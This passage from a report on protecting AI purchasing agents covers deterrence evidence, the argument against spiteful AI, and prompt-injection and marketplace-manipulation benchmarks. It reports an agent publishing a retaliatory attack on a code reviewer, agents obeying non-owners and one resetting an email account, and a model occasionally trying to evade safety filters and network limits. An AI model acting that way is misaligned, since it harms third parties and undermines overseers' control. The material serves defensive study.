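| Gap in theft between cars with and without the device | −72% | −51% |
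| Theft of older, unprotected cars after protected ones came on sale | +26% | +30% |
| Reduction after allowing for that shift | −46% | −37% |

The later journal version, *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), estimates a net reduction in car theft of 40 per cent. The displacement figure is the least certain, with a margin of error that runs from roughly no shift to a rise of about two-thirds. Even so, denial was cheap compared with the cost of theft. The journal version estimates that fitting 34 cars with a €50 device prevents one theft, for a total of €1,700. The working paper cites estimates of between €5,000 and €12,000 for what a theft costs society.

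The device worked best against casual thieves. It roughly halved theft in the two cheapest classes of car, but reduced theft of executive cars by only about 15 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Thieves had been stealing new executive cars about four times as often as new city cars, so the device was least effective for the cars most at risk. Police anecdotes suggest that joyriders gave up more readily than professionals, who could steal the keys or haul the car away on a flatbed truck. About ten years after the device appeared, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

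Whether theft shifts to unprotected cars depends on whether thieves can identify them. An immobiliser can't be seen from the pavement, but Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is, and thieves could recognise a Peugeot 205, a model that never had the device as standard. If thieves can't tell which cars are protected, every car becomes less attractive to steal, so hidden protection can also benefit owners who don't have it. Van Ours and Vollaard credit the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt with showing this for Lojack, a concealed tracking device.

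Displacement also shrinks as soft targets run out. Nick Morgan and three co-authors compared countries where immobilisers spread at different speeds. According to Russell Webster's summary of their report, thieves at first switched to older cars, and the devices had little effect on total theft. Once most cars had immobilisers, theft fell sharply. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves switched to motorcycles, but they checked only the overall trend in motorcycle theft, which had been falling since at least 1995.

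### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are more like the attacks an AI agent will face than wars or car thefts are, but the evidence on deterring them is mostly expert judgement. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Joseph Nye argues that the Cold War is a misleading model. Nuclear deterrence aimed to prevent every attack, but he thinks much of what happens online is closer to crime, which states deter only imperfectly.

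Nye adds two methods to denial and punishment. One is entanglement, where an attack would also hurt the attacker because the two sides depend on each other. The other is norms, where an attacker holds back for fear of damaging its reputation. Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019), in *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reproduce his summary of what each method can do:

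| Method | Whom it deters | Which attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | States and non-state groups | Major uses of force; sanctions can answer lesser attacks |
| Denial | Small states and non-state groups, but not the most capable and persistent intruders | Some crime and hacking; imperfect against advanced states |
| Entanglement | Major states such as China, less so North Korea | Major uses of force and major actions short of it |
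| Norms | Major states, less so rogue states; some non-state groups | Attacks on civilians; cybercrime; uses of force that the laws of war cover |

Nye thinks denial stops ordinary attackers but only hampers experts, which matches the Dutch experience with cars. He concludes that no single method will deter everybody, but that several together can deter more attacks than punishment alone. Uribe and colleagues also see a role for each method, depending on how severe the attack is. Few attackers can carry out a devastating attack, so the victim has fewer suspects and is more likely to identify the culprit, which makes punishment more useful. Minor attacks have many possible culprits, so deterring them depends mostly on denial and norms. This argument is plausible but not backed by measurements, and Uribe and colleagues label the graph that illustrates it as notional.

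Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence has already failed for cyberattacks that fall short of armed attack, because such attacks happen constantly. They want states to engage their adversaries continuously instead of threatening them. Soesanto's *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* extends the list of proposed deterrence mechanisms to six, including delegitimisation and reputation, but a longer list is less useful than data on which mechanisms work. Policies of refusing to pay ransomware gangs or kidnappers would be easier to test, because the demands and payments can at least be counted.

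### Paying to punish in the laboratory

Laboratory experimenters can give people the chance to punish and then take it away. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), 240 students played a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could put some into a common project. Every unit put in returned 0.4 to each player, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. A selfish player would put in nothing. In some rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and pay one unit to take three away from another player.

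Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that no two players met more than once, so nobody could gain later from punishing a free rider. More than four in five players punished somebody anyway. Contributions rose in the rounds with punishment and fell in the rounds without it, where many players ended up giving nothing. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. These players had a punitive disposition in the full sense, and it benefited strangers they never met again.

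Punishment may not benefit the people who carry it out. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners Don't Punish*, had 104 students in Boston play a repeated game in pairs. Cooperating cost a player one unit and gave the partner two or three, depending on the version. Defecting took one unit from the partner. Some students could also pay one unit to make the partner lose four. That option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who used it most earned least. High earners tended to answer defection with defection and then return to cooperation, much like the reciprocity that Huth found among successful defenders. The link between punishing and low earnings was a correlation in a small group of students, so it doesn't prove that punishing lowered anyone's earnings. Defection in this game also took money from the partner, which makes it harsher than withdrawing cooperation.

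Punishment can also fall on people who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a game like Fehr and Gächter's, played by 1,120 participants in 16 cities, except that each group stayed together for ten rounds. Some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston but common in Athens and Muscat, where players punished generous contributors about as heavily as free riders. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to fewer than six in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where people had weaker norms of civic cooperation and less faith in the rule of law.

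Players in these games have no means of denial. They can't hold back a contribution until the others have paid, as a bakery can with an invoice. The games therefore show what punishment achieves when people can't protect themselves, which is when it should be most useful.

### What carries over to AI agents

Displacement probably also occurs with AI agents, and may be worse. A car thief who wanted an older car had to go and find one, but a seller's agent can try the same false invoice on a thousand buyers with almost no extra effort. Careful checks at one bakery may just send the agent to others. The European rule reduced this problem by covering all new cars. AI developers could do something similar by improving a model that runs inside many agents, but a single workaround could then succeed against all of them. Van Ours and Vollaard worried about the same thing with immobilisers, since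 thieves could concentrate on defeating one uniform device. Thieves needed about ten years to do so, and the new method took preparation and technical knowledge, whereas software attackers could copy a workaround as soon as one of them found it.

The finding about severity is less likely to carry over to AI agents. If criminals ignore long sentences partly because they have never heard of them, an AI attacker that has read a marketplace's penalty rules might respond to severity much as the formula predicts. But it might also ignore the rules if it trades through a throwaway account.

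Human anger is an even less certain guide to how AI agents will behave. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students punished strangers without anyone telling them to. An AI agent might have picked up the same habit from human writing, or its developer might have trained it out, so researchers have to test agents directly. Some have begun to do this by giving language-model agents the option of using sanctions in similar games.

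Deterred attacks are hard to count with AI agents too, but a developer with many customers could estimate the deterrent effect by announcing strict invoice checks at a randomly chosen half of them and comparing how many false invoices each half receives. The developer would also need counts from before the announcement, because some of the extra attempts against the unprotected half might have been diverted from the protected half.

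## Why build AI agents that are not disposed to punish?

A desire for revenge can make an agent's threats believable. Anyone who wants an agent without that desire has to show that the desire does more harm than the extra credibility is worth.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton made that case in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written in 2023 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI could lead to suffering on a very large scale. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it values frustrating other agents' preferences for its own sake. Its spite may be directed at everyone, at a particular group, or at those it thinks have wronged it. The last of these is vengefulness, the most obvious source of a punitive disposition. An agent that punishes a cheat only because it expects to gain from the effect on others isn't spiteful.

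### Why a fight looks cheaper to a spiteful agent

Suppose the bakery and a mill both claim £1,000 that a marketplace is holding after a spoiled delivery. They can agree on a split or go through a formal dispute, which costs each side £200 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 200, or £300, from a dispute. Any split that gives the bakery between £300 and £700 is better for both.

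Now suppose the bakery's agent is vengeful towards the mill and values each pound the mill loses at 50p. If the mill offers a split that gives the bakery £300, the bakery gets the same amount on average whether it settles or not, but the dispute would leave the mill with £300 on average instead of £700. The agent counts the mill's £400 loss as a £200 gain, so it turns the offer down. It will settle only if the bakery gets at least £433. If the mill's agent is just as vengeful, the range of splits that both will accept shrinks to a third of what it was.

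| What each side would pay to cost the other £1 | Least the bakery accepts | Splits both accept (bakery's share) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £300 | £300 to £700 |
| 25p | £380 | £380 to £620 |
| 50p | £433 | £433 to £567 |
| £1 | £500 | £500 only |

If both sides knew these limits, they could still settle. But they usually have to guess, and a demand that would have fallen inside the wide range may fall outside the narrow one. Macé and colleagues trace conflict to this gamble, in which each side weighs a better deal against the risk that the other will refuse. Spite makes a fight seem less bad and a win more valuable, so spiteful agents gamble more. Macé and colleagues add that spite doesn't always raise the expected losses from conflict, presumably because a frightened opponent may give way.

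The main worry is about AI systems far more powerful than a purchasing agent. If such systems fought, they could destroy much of what people value, and a system that valued harm for its own sake might cause suffering deliberately. Spite could also stop AIs that share human values from forming alliances against those that don't.

Macé and colleagues focus on spite because they expect agents to generally try to preserve their preferences, which would make preferences last longer than other traits. Developers who fail to give an AI the right goals might still make it less spiteful, depending on how training forms goals. If early habits become lasting goals, developers have to predict which habits training will produce and which of them will last. If goals depend only on the training objective and the model's learning tendencies, developers can choose an objective that doesn't reward harm, but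 this fails if the model behaves well during training only to protect other goals. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a misaligned AI, but they say current knowledge doesn't rule it out.

### How training could produce spite

Developers could produce a spiteful agent unintentionally, and Macé and colleagues describe four ways this might happen. In one, spite works as a commitment device. If a developer trains buying agents against selling agents that can tell which buyers are vengeful, the sellers may offer those buyers better terms, and training then favours vengeful buyers. Economists have modelled the same process in human evolution, where people pursue their own preferences and selection favours the preferences that serve them best.

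Training can also reward harm directly. Suppose a developer runs ten buying agents in a simulated market and keeps only the top earner. One agent is about to finish second, with £90 when its rival has £100. If it spends £5 on sabotage that costs the rival £20, it finishes with £85 and the rival with £80, so the developer keeps that agent. If the developer instead scored each agent on its own earnings, the sabotage would lower the agent's score.

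An agent may also acquire a disposition to punish by copying human behaviour or by inferring what people want it to do. People often retaliate when it does them no good, like the students who paid to punish strangers they would never meet again.

Finally, a habit of punishing that began as a deterrent may generalise badly. A 2019 review by Joshua Jackson and two co-authors, cited by Macé and colleagues, suggests that deterrence may be among the weakest immediate motives for human revenge. For example, when people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future offences.

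Training could fail to correct an AI agent's disposition to punish too harshly. Suppose a developer trains a buying agent and a selling agent together until both play grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats once and then punishing it for ever. Neither cheats, because the penalty would be ruinous, so neither ever punishes. Training corrects behaviour by scoring what agents do, so a buyer that would ruin the seller over one short delivery scores the same as a buyer that would withhold one order. Macé and colleagues add that training may even favour the harsher agent, since "harm whoever cheats" could be a simpler rule to learn than working out a suitable penalty each time.

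After deployment, a lorry breaks down and 170 sacks arrive instead of 200. The agent carries out the threat for the first time, against a mill that did nothing wrong. The threat had prevented all cheating in training, so nobody had found out that it was excessive. Macé and colleagues call this a toy example. Real training usually includes some accidental cheating, which would trigger the penalty and reveal the harm it does. Even then, training would correct the agent only if the penalty lowered the agent's score, and ruining a seller may cost a large buyer very little.

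Macé and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could:

- score agents on their own results instead of their rank
- replace zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills
- tell human demonstrators how to behave in disputes, or filter out vengeful examples
- search for situations that provoke an agent into conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there

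The last remedy addresses the grim-trigger problem because it forces the agent to reveal what it would do. But the developer also has to tell spite from justified punishment, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Macé and colleagues want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but only to deter it, not out of a desire to hurt the offender. They say developers might in principle train an agent to commit to a punishment policy in advance, but think this may be difficult in practice.

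So their argument is against spite, not against all punishment. It supports building an agent with no punitive disposition only if developers can't reliably build one that punishes without spite. For a purchasing agent, the simpler design, with no punitive disposition, is also easier to test. If the bakery's agent should never harm a seller except to stop an attack or recover a loss, a tester who sees it harm one in any other case has found a fault. If it may also punish to deter, the tester has to judge whether it acted to deter or out of spite.

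### Threats between powerful agents

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against bringing threats into dealings with AI systems at all. He considers how humans might deter an AI from rebelling by threatening to punish it. Suppose an AI values cooperating with humans at 10 and a successful rebellion at 100, and rates its chance of success at one in five. If it values failure at 0, rebelling has an expected value of 20, so it rebels. Humans could deter it by threatening a punishment that lowers the value of failure below −12.5, or by denial, which means cutting its chance of success below one in ten.

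Carlsmith objects on moral grounds that the AI's suffering may matter. Humans would have created it, shaped its motives and limited its options, and might have given it no way to decline to take part. Threatening it as well seems to him especially disturbing. He thinks any punishment should at least meet the standards for punishing people, by being limited, humane, proportionate and sensitive to the offender's circumstances and state of mind. He doubts that even those standards are high enough, given how badly people have often treated prisoners.

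Carlsmith's prudential objection doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer. An agent that carries out a threat makes things worse for someone else, even when doing so no longer achieves anything. He thinks this kind of conflict between powerful agents is about the worst way the future could go wrong, and the strategic pressures that might prevent it seem unstable to him. He therefore wants humanity not to be the first to make threats, and to treat other agents as it would like them to treat it. Otherwise, an AI could fairly see the humans as the extortionists and refuse to give in. He admits that the game theory can get complicated, and offers this approach as a first approximation.

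The moral objection only partly carries over to AI agents that punish other parties. The bakery didn't create the mill, and the mill can trade elsewhere. But the people who work at the mill can certainly suffer, so the requirement of proportion applies to them at least as strongly, and the grim-trigger agent doesn't meet it. If the target is another AI agent, we again don't know whether it can suffer.

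The prudential objection carries over better, though on a smaller scale. A vengeful purchasing agent would add one more party willing to destroy value for no further benefit, and a developer who put the same model into thousands of agents would add thousands. A defender of such agents could reply that an agent that punishes only wrongdoing didn't start the conflict, and Carlsmith's rule against moving first doesn't fully answer this. But the two sides may disagree about who started it. The mill whose lorry broke down would see the bakery's retaliation as an unprovoked attack, and if the mill's own agent was built to punish, that agent would retaliate in turn.

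### Do current AI systems punish?

Some language models choose to punish when a game allows it. In an experiment reported in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another. The split was even or slightly unfair, from 16–14 to 20–10. The participant, who had 10 points and no stake in the split, could accept it or give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player gained nothing from the punishment. Each of the 60 rounds involved new players, so punishing couldn't improve anyone's later behaviour towards the participant.

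Liu and colleagues gave the game to 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They ran each model once for each participant, using that person's age, gender and psychological test scores. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were 11.7 times the human odds, so where a person had a 50 per cent chance of punishing, o3-mini would have about a 92 per cent chance. R1's odds were about 45 times the human odds.

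The human participants punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as they had to give up more points to punish. The models accepted an even split but punished a 16–14 split at a high rate, and that rate stayed about the same as the split became more unfair. They were also less sensitive to how many points they had to give up, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it had to give up more. In the setting where punishing takes the most points, an agent that punishes a 16–14 split gives up 9 of its 10 points to take 16 from the divider. This destroys 25 of the 40 points in the game in response to a two-point difference.

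Asking the models to rate their feelings before deciding made them punish more, as it did with people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to guide their decisions and didn't simply inherit the pattern from human writing. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because a question about feelings may lead a model to write about anger, and a model that has learned from human writing may then choose what an angry person would choose. That would fit the imitation route to spite, although the experiment can't distinguish between the four routes.

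The study has other limits as a guide to the bakery's agent. The models had nothing real to lose. The people had little to lose, since 10 points were worth a tenth of a yuan, but they still paid attention to cost. The game offered no milder penalty and no way to protest or protect the victim, so an agent that objected to an unfair split could only wipe out the divider's earnings or let the split stand. Liu and colleagues also found that the personal profiles made the models behave more like people. The models are also old, with the newest version dating from May 2025. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, which work through a problem before answering, were more sensitive to cost than the other two, so later models may be more restrained. Still, the experiment is evidence that a developer can't assume an untested language model won't be disposed to punish.

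### An agent that attacked its reviewer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh after he rejected a code change it had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because matplotlib requires a person who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work on the internet. Shambaugh describes this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post on his blog, The Shamblog, and in three follow-ups under the same title.

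The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words disparaging Shambaugh's character. He believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. If so, the post was an attempt at compellence as well as retaliation. In a follow-up a few days later, he explained that he had set the task aside for beginners to learn from, and that the maintainers had since decided the improvement wasn't worth making, so they would have rejected the code anyway. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

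Shambaugh's first post said that the agent had acted autonomously, but his later ones are more careful. He found from the agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out that someone had told the software to attack. The news site Ars Technica published an article with fake quotations from Shambaugh. It later admitted that AI had made them up and withdrew the article.

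The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and said that the project was a social experiment. According to the operator's account, reproduced in The Shamblog, the agent received only messages of five to ten words, and the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", along with a crude instruction not to behave badly towards people. It didn't mention revenge. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

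Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are his own estimates, and he was the target. The operator is anonymous and had a motive to play down any involvement, and no outsider has seen the full logs. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so we can't tell from this case which model, if any, was responsible.

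Even so, the case shows a problem that better attribution wouldn't solve. The agent identified the right person, but he hadn't wronged it. He had applied a published rule to a piece of code. If the operator's account is true, a general instruction to stand firm was enough to produce the retaliation, without anyone asking for it. The bakery's agent will receive plenty of legitimate refusals, such as a seller declining to lower a price or a bank questioning a payment. If it were disposed to punish, it could treat any of them as an offence.

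### Would a peaceful agent get worse deals?

The main objection to removing spite is that others may exploit an agent they know won't retaliate. In the £1,000 dispute, the vengeful agent refuses anything below £433, while the peaceful one accepts £300. A mill that knows which kind it faces can offer the peaceful agent £133 less. Macé and colleagues accept that an AI that shares human values might get worse deals from its competitors if they saw it as less spiteful.

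They expect the effect to be small, because other agents may react very little to a change in how spiteful an AI is. Those agents may know too little about what shapes its preferences, or they may have committed to a policy before the change. To test the claim about knowledge, suppose the mill in the dispute makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing which kind of agent it faces. If it offers £433, either kind accepts and the mill keeps £567. If it offers £300, it keeps £700 when the agent is peaceful but has to fight a vengeful one, which leaves it with £300 on average. The lower offer is better for the mill unless it thinks the chance of meeting a vengeful agent is more than one in three.

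If the mill thinks the chance is higher than that, it offers £433 and both agents do equally well. If it thinks the chance is lower, it offers £300. The peaceful agent accepts, while the vengeful agent fights and also ends up with £300 on average, at great cost to the mill. So in a single dispute, a vengeful agent earns no more than a peaceful one, and Macé and colleagues are right, unless the mill can tell the two apart.

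Sellers may well be able to tell which agents are vengeful, however. A person's temper is hard to read, but the same AI model may run inside thousands of purchasing agents, so a seller can try small frauds on many of them and record what happens. A developer might also announce that its agents never retaliate. Even if sellers couldn't tell agents apart, they might notice a change across the whole market. If half of all purchasing agents were vengeful and every developer then removed the trait, the chance of meeting a vengeful agent would fall from one in two to zero, and every buyer would receive the lower offer. One developer can remove spite with little harm to buyers if nobody notices, but the harm may be much larger if the whole industry does it.

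The reply also weakens the commitment route, one of the four routes to spite. Macé and colleagues note that in economists' models, selection doesn't favour preferences about other people's welfare when nobody can observe them. If sellers can't see that an agent is vengeful, vengefulness can't win it better terms in training. If they can see it, the commitment route is a real danger, but removing spite also brings a real loss. The other three routes don't depend on what sellers can see, so there is reason to watch how agents are trained in either case.

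The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, an essay on bargaining between AIs that can read each other's programs, gives some support to the argument about earlier commitments. If Bob reads Alice's program before choosing his own, Alice has an incentive to write one that demands more from anyone who has read it. Bob may therefore do better not to read it, in which case he can't react to how spiteful Alice is. This could matter for advanced AIs that negotiate by exchanging code, but a mill's agent that haggles in ordinary messages has no such reason to ignore what it knows about the bakery.

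Macé and colleagues also point out that efforts to reduce spite probably matter most when developers have failed to give an AI the right goals, and people have less reason to mind if others exploit such an AI. This is little comfort to the bakery, because its agent is working for the bakery, which pays for any worse deal.

On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to do harm. For a purchasing agent, whether it helps depends largely on what else the agent can do to avoid a bad deal. In the £1,000 dispute, the bakery could keep delivery records good enough to cut its own cost of a formal dispute from £200 to £50. Even if its chance of winning stayed the same, the dispute would then be worth £450 to it, so a peaceful agent would refuse anything less, which is more than the vengeful agent's £433. The bakery can also show the mill its records.

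## How can an AI agent make attacks on it fail?

Good records help the bakery once a dispute has started. An agent that won't retaliate also needs protections that work earlier, by lowering the attacker's chance of success (p), shrinking the prize (G) or raising the cost of trying (c).

| Protection | What it changes for the attacker | Where developers can build it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to planted instructions and manipulation | Lowers p; raises c, because the attacker needs more or better attempts | In the model, with filters around it |
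| Limits on what a hijacked agent can lose | Lowers G | Around the model |
| Checks before value changes hands | Lowers p; escrow and small steps also lower G | Around the model, though the model may do some of the checking |
| Redundancy and recovery | Lowers G for sabotage and extortion; lowers p when a second system has to agree | Around the model |

The last column matters because a language model's behaviour is probabilistic. Training can make the bakery's agent very likely, but not certain, to ignore an instruction hidden in a product page. A rule that the bank enforces, such as a £500 daily cap, holds even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely.

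### Resisting planted instructions

A language model receives both its principal's orders and a seller's product page as text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an order. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and NIST, the American standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking. A hijacked agent still has all its principal's permissions, so it can pay the attacker directly.

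Testers usually report how often an attacker gets through within a given number of attempts. Many of the published results come from benchmarks built by Gray Swan, an AI security firm. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, reprints the results that Anthropic published with its model Opus 5 in July 2026. The older results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The newest are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

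| Model | Test | 1 attempt | 10 to 15 attempts | 100 to 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10) | 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Working through a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | 78.6% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | – |
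| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, July 2026 | – | 20.0% (15) | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | – | 2.3% (15) | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan, December 2026 | – | 64.7% (15) | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December 2026 | – | 94.3% (15) | – |

Only rows from the same test are comparable, and Gray Swan appears to have revised its benchmark between July and December. Even so, the best models now resist attacks far better than the weakest. An attacker who gets 15 attempts almost always hijacks Nemotron, a model Nvidia publishes for anyone to run, but hijacks Gemini 4 Argon only about one time in 43.

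Extra attempts help an attacker less than the success rate of a single attempt would suggest. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 99 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 63 per cent. Some situations seem to be much harder to exploit than others.

How the agent works matters as much as which model it runs. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. But when Anthropic tested it as a browser agent, against an attacker that adapted to its responses, VentureBeat reports that 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded before safeguards. Two months later, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack worked on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software across 129 scenarios. That is a big improvement, although the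 failure rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2 per cent. The security vendor Alice got much worse results when it ran eight leading models as office agents. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) reports that every model failed in most of the 147 scenarios. Both companies benefit from the results they reported, so the bakery would do best to test its own agent on its own invoices.

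Developers can't make agents more resistant just by training them on more attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which such training left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may repeat the same one. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem of planted instructions may never be fully solved.

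Filters around the model greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. In Anthropic's tests of its agent for the Chrome browser, an automated attacker succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 per cent of the time with improved safeguards. For the weaker Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8 to 1.9 per cent, so the weaker model with safeguards resisted attacks better than the stronger one without them. *BrowseSafe* (2025), a study of browser agents, also combines defences inside the model with defences in the surrounding software.

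Microsoft has tried to block attacks with a fixed rule instead of relying on a model that will only probably resist them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes its FIDES system, which uses information-flow control: software outside the model tracks where each piece of text came from and blocks sensitive actions that untrusted text has influenced. Such a rule could stop a planted instruction from redirecting the bakery's payments. It would also stop the agent from acting on an honest mill's message that it has changed banks, so somebody at the bakery would have to update the payment details by hand. A trained model might handle the honest message correctly, but it might also believe a dishonest one.

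### Resisting manipulation in a market

A seller can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for the offer they chose. The researchers gave a business either an honest description or one containing fake awards, invented reviews, scares about rivals, or basic or strong planted instructions.

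Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, with manipulative businesses typically receiving fewer than one of three possible payments, though Gemini showed some weakness to the strong planted instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. They often sent every payment to the manipulator when given planted instructions, and the two small models also sent extra payments in response to fake awards and reviews. Another small model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulators very little, but only because it was bad at completing purchases. Tests of resistance therefore need to record whether the agent still does its job.

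All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably resist manipulation better. The agents' tendency to accept the first offer they received may be harder to remove, because it affected every model tested, including the ones that resisted manipulation. They chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never, which gave the quickest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller could therefore win the bakery's custom with a poor but honestly described offer by replying within a second.

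The bakery can fix this outside the model by blocking any payment until the agent has three offers or an hour has passed. This can delay a purchase by up to an hour, which matters if an oven has broken down but not if the agent is ordering next month's flour. No rule about planted instructions would catch a fake award, so the agent has to check the award with whoever gives it.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can lose

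An attacker's expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the amount they can steal, so limiting losses strengthens the deterrent effect of a model's resistance to hijacking. Suppose a hijacked agent could empty a £10,000 account. An attacker with a 2 per cent chance of hijacking it expects to gain £200. If the bank caps the agent's spending at £500 a day and the bakery notices the theft within the day, the expected gain falls to £10, which only covers the cost of preparing the false invoice in the earlier example. If attacks on the model succeed 94.3 per cent of the time, the same cap leaves an expected gain of about £470, and the bakery would have to cut the cap to under £11 to remove the profit. Benchmark rates are only a rough guide to real attacks, but no sensible cap would make attacks on a model that weak unprofitable.

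Other limits work the same way. The bakery can let its agent pay only approved accounts, give it read-only access to the order book, or require a person's approval for spending above a set amount. Google's payment protocol for agents (Bansal et al.) uses cryptographically signed mandates, so a payment can depend on what the principal authorised as well as what the agent requests.

An experiment in February 2026 showed what can happen without such limits. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked the matplotlib reviewer. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. All six had email accounts, a shared chat server, long-term memory and unrestricted control of their own virtual machines, and they could rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them.

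The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, wasted resources in endless loops and were vulnerable to people impersonating an owner. In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent gave it a made-up password to keep secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account. It asked her twice to confirm, when it should have asked its owner, then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

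The agents also resisted in five of the cases that Shapira and colleagues report. They recognised planted instructions in a broadcast message, refused to help forge an email, declined to tamper with data directly and rejected an attempt at social engineering. In the fifth case, they coordinated with one another over a suspicious request to see their configuration files. Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often agents fail, since one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They also ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Their findings therefore show the risks of careless deployment, but are a poor measure of how a well-confined agent would do.

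An agent that can rewrite its own instructions can also delete a spending limit written there. Even without an attacker, an agent may treat a limit as an obstacle. While monitoring Opus 5, Anthropic caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and a purchasing agent whose limit is £20 too low for a good deal might do something similar. The bank should enforce the limit, using credentials that the agent can't change.

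Security specialists give such limits a high priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would do most to make AI secure, and permission frameworks for agents ranked third. The report discloses that two of the companies employing some of its contributors sell related services.

Every limit also blocks some legitimate purchases. A £500 cap stops the agent from buying a £900 oven part at midnight, and a list of approved sellers can rule out better deals elsewhere. Human approval has limits too, because a manager who has to approve forty payments a day will soon approve them without looking. But Bansal and colleagues found that giving agents more choice often made them choose worse. When the market returned 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4 per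 cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. For agents like those, a short list may do customers little harm, as long as whoever draws it up chooses well.

### Checking before value changes hands

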